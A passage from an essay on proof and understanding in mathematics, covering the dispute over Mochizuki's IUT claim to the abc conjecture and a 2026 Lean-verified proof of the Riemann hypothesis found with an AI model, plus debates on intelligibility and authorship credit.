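Scholze and Stix raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the diagram does fit together, up to a "blurring" that the theory allows. They thought the blurring would have to be about as large as the factors themselves, which would hide the differences between the factors and make the inequality useless.

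### Copies

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory, and he has not changed his mind. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) has a long section on "mathematical misunderstandings", much of it about when two copies of something can be treated as the same. Scholze and Stix had treated copies as the same freely. They admitted that their simplifications were radical, but said Mochizuki had accepted some of them and had not convinced them that the others were illegitimate.

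Simplifying in this way can go wrong. The two ends of a piece of string are exactly alike, but treating them as one point turns the string into a loop. In that case anyone can say what the simplification destroyed, since a loop has no ends. Mochizuki needs to give a similar answer for IUT by showing where the proof of the inequality uses the difference between the copies. His text gives a reader little help in finding this. At the critical point, he writes that one reaches the inequality by interpreting the preceding discussion in the notation of the corollary.

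In 2021 the papers appeared in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal of Mochizuki's institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote that year in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that belief in the proof was confined to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. nLab, an online reference work written by mathematicians, lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture. In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered about a million dollars for a paper exposing a flaw in the theory. Nobody has won it, but this is weak evidence that the proof is correct, since most people who think the theory is flawed believe Scholze and Stix have already described the flaw.

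### Attempts at repair, and a computer check

Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, has tried to rebuild Mochizuki's argument with more familiar mathematics and has claimed a proof of abc. Mochizuki has denounced this work, and other specialists have not accepted it as a proof either. The abc conjecture was still open in January, when Waldschmidt (2026) gave the lecture *The abc of Number Theory*.

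Meanwhile, Mochizuki and some outsiders turned to Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, and sketches "skeletal" code for the disputed step. ZEN University reported that researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada began a separate project to check the theory in March 2026 (*ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification*, 2026). Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, is one of the best-known advocates of IUT in Japan.

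In July the interim report of Project LANA (2026) identified a specific compatibility problem at the end of the argument, in the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki has to relate a construction that starts directly from the object of size Q to another that he obtains by his reconstruction methods. The team may yet solve the problem. But it had every reason to hope that the theory works, so its getting stuck in the same passage as Scholze and Stix counts for more than another sceptic's complaint.

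Lean might not end the argument over copies, because whoever writes the code decides whether two copies count as the same. Each side could formalise its own version of the step and deny that the other's was faithful. But the abc conjecture is stated using only whole numbers and primes. If Lean accepted a proof that ran from the axioms all the way to that statement, the choices made along the way would no longer matter. A failed attempt would settle much less, because the people writing the code might be at fault.

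### What a failure to follow shows

Mochizuki's supporters are right that failing to follow an argument does not refute it. They can also reasonably explain why such a long theory depends on such a short step. In étale cohomology, which Alexander Grothendieck and others developed in the 1960s, most of the effort goes into building the right framework. Some major theorems then follow from routine checks, and an expert may be unable to single out a main step.

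But mathematicians in many countries learned étale cohomology, taught it to others and used it to prove theorems that people outside the subject wanted. In the fourteen years since IUT appeared, this has not happened with the step to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's earlier theorem that one can recover certain curves from their symmetries alone impressed Scholze and Stix, and some French mathematicians work with the Kyoto group on related ideas without taking any interest in abc. Since other mathematicians have been able to learn some of his ideas, it is harder to blame his style or his readers' laziness for their failure to learn this step.

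How much the experts' failure to follow the proof counts against it also depends on how they failed. In 2012 their failure meant very little, because hardly anyone had tried. If readers give up in different places, they may just be tired or lack background, but if several get stuck at the same line, something is probably missing there. Some had independently reported trouble with the proof of Corollary 3.12 before the meeting in Kyoto.

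Carlos Simpson had a counterexample to Voevodsky's theorem but could not find the faulty step in the proof. Scholze and Stix point to a step in Mochizuki's proof that they consider faulty, but they have no counterexample to the corollary, so it might be true even if Mochizuki has not proved it.

Three months after the papers appeared, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that proof is a social construct, and that someone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians. This goes too far as a definition of proof, because if Lean accepted the whole of IUT tomorrow, the argument would have been valid all along. It seems fair as a rule about effort, though, since one author who knows the theory can explain a step with far less work than hundreds of readers each spending 500 hours looking for the explanation. The rule also fits the expectation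 that a proof should be transferable, meaning that its steps can convince trained strangers.

### Do the followers understand it?

The mathematicians who say they understand IUT can lecture on it, write surveys of it and answer questions in its vocabulary. They therefore seem to have the first two abilities on Hills's list, following an explanation and giving one in their own words. But people can also explain an argument that does not work, as Ramanujan could with his reasoning about primes. If the step to Corollary 3.12 fails, these mathematicians do not understand why abc is true, because the reasons they would give do not establish it. They could still understand IUT, as a historian of astronomy can understand Ptolemy's system.

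One test of understanding is being able to use the theory. In 2022 Mochizuki, Fesenko and three colleagues published a version with explicit numbers and used it to derive Fermat's Last Theorem for prime exponents above about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. This shows that they can calculate with the theory, but it is little evidence that the theory is sound, because Wiles had already proved that result.

A better test of understanding is to change the problem. The powers of 9 give infinitely many sums whose c is larger than the radical, so abc would be false with the power 1 in place of 1.01. Any sound proof must therefore fail if someone lowers the power to 1, and a follower who understands the proof should be able to point to the step that fails. They should also be able to merge the disputed copies and show the first line that then becomes false.

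The answers would have to satisfy someone who does not already believe them. A sceptical number theorist might spend a few months with one of Mochizuki's followers and then be able to write out the disputed step in her own terms. If other sceptics could check what she had written, that would be strong evidence that both she and her teacher understood it. Until then, the followers deserve credit for knowing the theory well, but outsiders have no good reason to credit them with understanding why abc is true.

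### Another route to abc

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture, working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), their list of results also includes Vojta's conjecture, which has abc as a special case. Alpöge wrote that the key was finding the right definition.

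Their first release gave only the statements, written for Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where each proof would go. The writer Aakash Gupta compared this to Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 to establish that he had it first. Unlike Hooke, Alpöge published the results themselves and held back the proofs, as Ramanujan had. Mathematicians also had more reason for confidence than Hardy had in 1913, because less than three weeks earlier Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the teams behind Lean certified the next day. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, noted that the abc proofs were missing and said he expected them soon.

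A proof by this route would not vindicate Mochizuki, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. It would also rule out a counterexample to abc, so anyone looking for a mistake in IUT would have to examine the disputed step itself. Fewer people may now want to do that, because for most number theorists abc was the only reason to consider spending the 500 hours.

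## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked by computer, not yet understood

Mochizuki says he understands his proof, but most experts cannot check it. By contrast, computers now let mathematicians be sure that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it.

### Four colours

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken came close to this in 1976, when they proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their plan is easy to follow. If any maps need five colours, at least one of them has the fewest countries. If this smallest map contained a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to nothing would leave a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of the colours, leaving at least one for the country when it is put back. The smallest map therefore can't contain a country like this.

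Appel and Haken found well over a thousand more complicated arrangements that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain, and showed that such a map would have to contain at least one of them. So no map needs five colours. A person can follow everything except the check of the arrangements, which took a computer more than a thousand hours.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. Until then, he thought, every proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through all of it and see that it held. He imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. Simon publishes many good proofs, then begins to justify some steps only by reporting that he has checked them, in work too long for anyone else to read. Because he is always right, the Martians come to accept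 "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was similar. In his view, our grounds for trusting computers are good but come from experience, so nobody knows the four-colour theorem by reasoning alone.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof.

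Appel and Haken's programs could also have contained mistakes. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, removed most of that doubt by completing a version of the proof in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean that checks formal proofs. His work made the theorem more certain but did not help people understand it better.

### What a proof assistant checks

Here is a proof of Anna's formula for the odd numbers in Lean.

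```
import Mathlib

def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => rw [oddSum, ih]; ring
```

The definition starts the sum at 0 and adds the next odd number at each step. The theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n × n. The proof shows that this is true for 0, and that if it is true for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, makes it true for n + 1. The command "ring" does the algebra.

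Lean turns these commands into a much longer proof that includes every step, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether the error came from a bug in "ring" or from the person or AI model who wrote the code, so nobody has to trust the author.

But somebody has to read the definition. If it had set oddSum n equal to n × n, the theorem would only have stated that n × n equals n × n, and the kernel would have accepted a statement that has nothing to do with odd numbers.

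On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a list of four questions about Lean proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them. Does the Lean version of the theorem mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does Lean accept the files without errors? Is the theorem they prove the one that the author announced? And does the proof get through only because of a bug in the kernel? Mathematicians needed the list eight days later to assess the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

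### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Each complex zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the count of primes. Riemann conjectured that all these zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½. A zero to the right of this line would add a larger wave.

The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to 100 million by 754. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error at 100 million is at most about 7,330, and a similar limit applies to every number from 2,657 upwards. Before 2026, computers had found more than twelve trillion zeros on the critical line and none off it. But people had been wrong about primes before, even when every calculation supported them.

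On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, but no ordinary paper. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

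The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the proof and answered all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had examined it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's statement. Several independent kernels had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept anything false.

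Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. He reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

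So Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and anybody who has heard of these checks from a reliable source knows that it is true. The evidence is in one respect better than for the classification of finite simple groups, because the formal definitions used here are short and many people have read them, while few have examined those of the sporadic groups.

These reasons for belief still include facts about computers, as Tymoczko would point out, but mathematicians have checked the proof with several programs written by different people, and anyone can run those programs again at home.

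### What Alpöge understood

In his note, Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered a large area of the mathematics around it. He has little command of one of the argument's main ingredients, automorphic forms (functions with a great deal of symmetry) on larger groups. He wrote that near the end of the work "Claude far outpaced me". He promised to try to understand the argument, give talks about it and write it up properly.

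He also wrote that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. A few days later he said that the length was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, still several times the length of the classification.

The idea behind the proof comes from a method Sergei Stepanov invented around 1969 to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

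Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a chain of "theta lifts", which turn automorphic forms on one group into automorphic forms on another. Alpöge credits Claude with the most surprising suggestion, that the chain should have about √X links for primes up to X, or about 10,000 links for primes up to 100 million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that number theorists understand well. The estimate, proved using the chain, is that over certain very long ranges, which can be found as far out as one likes, a weighted count of the primes never rises much more than √x above its expected value. A zero to the right of the line would push the count higher than that somewhere in those ranges, so there are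 none. Zeros also come in pairs mirrored across the line, so a zero at 0.7 would require another at 0.3. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left, and they all lie on the line.

Any number theorist could reconstruct the last two steps after a hint. The estimate is the hardest part, and people are still looking for the plan behind it, even though computers have checked the whole proof. This differs from the four-colour theorem, where people understood the plan and a computer checked the cases.

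### Making it shorter, making it clear

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only 6.6 per cent of the code belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Volunteers trimmed the 17.5 million lines by about a fifth. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, shortened the proof far more by rewriting all of it. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines and their readable edition about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on a good desktop computer. Rubinstein's group checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all six accepted it.

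Progress then slowed. On 27 November, Dehaye (2026) reported in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition without shortening it. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on his own shorter version, thinks more progress will take a bigger step, and he still does not find the proof elegant.

Even if understanding is compression, as Wilkenfeld proposes, shrinking the proof file more than two-hundredfold doesn't show that people understand the proof much better, since nobody has memorized 76,000 lines of Lean. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because people need headings, comments and repetition that a computer doesn't.

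Accounts in ordinary mathematical language have also begun to appear. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, without proving those statements. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University followed with a 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust, and Rubinstein added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.

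Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof. They already knew it was right, whereas people went to workshops on IUT partly to find out whether the IUT proof was right.

Rubinstein's guide shows well how much was understood at the time. A careful reader could learn why the hypothesis follows from the thirteen statements, and could know from Lean that the theorem is true. Like Ben, who followed part of what his friend showed him, this reader understands part of the proof, but most of the difficulty lies in proving the thirteen statements.

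### A proof that fits on a page

Understanding came much faster with Erdős problem 1196, which Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in the 1960s. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, had given it to GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, which produced a proof in April 2026.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member n has the weight 1/(n log n), using natural logarithms. The weights of 6, 10 and 15 are about 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, which add up to 0.161. Primitive sets can be infinite, but Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if all the members are large, the weights cannot add up to much more than 1. Jared Lichtman had proved that they cannot add up to much more than about 1.4.

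The main idea of the solution needs only a little probability. Imagine a path that climbs through the whole numbers, multiplying by a prime or a power of a prime at each step, such as 2, 6, 30, 120. The chances of each multiplication can be set so that the path visits any large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n). Each number on the path divides all the later ones, so the path can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1, and these chances equal the weights apart from a small error.

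The model's text was hard to read. Lichtman said it took an expert to work out the intended argument, and he, Terence Tao and others soon rewrote the text. Number theorists had been using a different starting point, and they already knew from other problems the formula that sets the probabilities.

When Price received the answer, he did not know that the conjecture was true, because AI models also produce convincing proofs that are wrong and he could not tell whether this was one of them. He learned that it was true when experts confirmed the proof. Alpöge had better grounds for believing his proof on the day he released it, because Lean had already accepted it, but anyone who ran the code would have had the same grounds.

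The two cases differ much more in who understands the result. Many number theorists now understand the solution to problem 1196 as Carla and David understand the sum of the odd numbers. These number theorists could reconstruct the solution from the idea of a path that can visit the set only once, and they can look for other problems where that idea works. Price could probably follow the solution too. When Maier wrote about the Riemann proof on 22 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

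### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, answer that it does. In their view, proofs have justified mathematical beliefs because people could grasp and share them. A proof gives a reason that does not rest on testimony, since in principle anyone can check it. They recognise that many people regard formal proofs as the ideal, but argue that the large number of machine-made ones should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

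The argument from testimony is weaker against the Riemann proof than it seems. Someone who runs the compact edition at home does not take Alpöge's word for anything. They have to trust the kernel, whereas Grace has to trust a hundred authors, most of whom she has never met.

Proofs in ordinary language can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. People could read and discuss Masullo's proof, but it did not justify believing the theorem.

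De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what the proof is for. Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are like Aristotle's observer, who knows that an eclipse is happening but not why. A mathematician who wanted to know why the primes behave as they do learned very little from the news that Lean had accepted 17 million lines.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog, Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari disagrees with Brian Conrad, another number theorist, who told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argues that a proof used to exist only together with its author's understanding and can now exist without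 it. He ends by writing that the work on the hypothesis can now begin.

A reader of the post added that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. The comparison is fair on the question of whether to accept the theorem. But almost every part of the classification once had an author who understood it, while the Riemann proof contains parts that no one has yet understood.

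I think Calegari is right about releasing the proof. Correctness is enough for knowledge, and knowledge is useful before anyone can explain it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of earlier results assumed the hypothesis, so all of them now hold without that condition.

The test for prime numbers that Grace read about in a stranger's letter is an example. She could not rely on it because she didn't know how the writer had chosen the numbers to try. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that if the generalized hypothesis is true, any number n that is not prime must fail a slightly stricter form of the test for some number up to 2(log n)². For 91 the limit is about 40, and for a number of 100 digits it is about 106,000. Anyone who finds that n passes for every number up to the limit now has a proof that n is prime, whoever they are.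 Since 2002, mathematicians have had a test that needs no such assumption, but it is slower.

### The first proof and the right proof

The wish to understand as well as to know is older than AI. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. He thought the arguments over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to understand the theorem in addition to knowing it was true.

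Thurston had learned this from his own career. Early on, he proved so many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) that within a few years people were leaving the field. Some warned students not to enter it, saying that Thurston was cleaning it out. He had written for experts, and outsiders found his papers hard to learn from. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought. He proved fewer theorems himself, and the subject grew.

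Tao argued for something similar in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026. McBurnett quotes him as asking mathematicians to put less weight on being first to prove a result and more on digesting proofs. By digesting, Tao means explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs, and finally finding each result "its right proof rather than its first proof", which he calls the most valuable stage.

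The prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, shows how long it can take to find a proof that is easier to understand. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896 with long and delicate arguments. In 1980, Donald Newman found a proof that a student can learn in an afternoon.

Machines may speed this up. Alpöge expects great simplifications. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, although its result still depended on three published theorems. Adapting a proof to a new problem is one of the best signs of understanding, which raises the question of whether Claude understands the Riemann proof. If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad holds, Claude must have a good deal of it, because it helped to find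 the proof and then to rewrite it in a small fraction of the length.

But Claude did badly at another of those abilities. Alpöge saw that Theorem 1 in the enormous prose version began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either more or less than ½. Tao calls the record of AI models at exposition "decidedly mixed", because they dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Someone who knows which steps matter usually does the reverse.

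### Splitting up the credit

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes David Holmes on why authorship has become so hard to settle. Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026. An author, he wrote, used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer further questions. Other people also judged an author's ability by the work.

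Price did none of these things for problem 1196, apart from sharing responsibility for passing it on. He deserves thanks for asking, but the solution was not his achievement in the way the 1535 contest was Tartaglia's. Alpöge has a much better claim to the Riemann proof. He had become familiar with the tools over many years, worked on the proof with Claude for weeks, and found a simpler problem in which two of the main ideas came together. But he could not answer every question about the result, and Claude supplied some of its best ideas.

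The Leiden Declaration holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, Google DeepMind still lists its researchers, and Anthropic has named its model as an author. An August paper on the zeta function (Claude, 2026) attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Ralph Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result.

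This is clearer than a list of names, because a reader can see who did what. But if someone found a mistake in the argument, the author could not be embarrassed by it, and the people who could be have promised only to communicate the argument well. This matters less for a proof that Lean has checked, because there is hardly any chance of a mistake.

Credit may shift towards people who explain mathematics. In an essay that McBurnett quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money, where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it will soon stop working as money. They expect theorems to lose value in the same way, and think that teaching and exposition, which Thurston noted had earned mathematicians little credit, should now bring recognition.

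On Hexagon, a new website where mathematicians post papers before publication, discovery and understanding are already treated separately. Someone must take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it they understand. Under these rules, Price could have posted a proof he could not judge, as long as he said so, and Alpöge could have posted his and named the parts he still had to learn.
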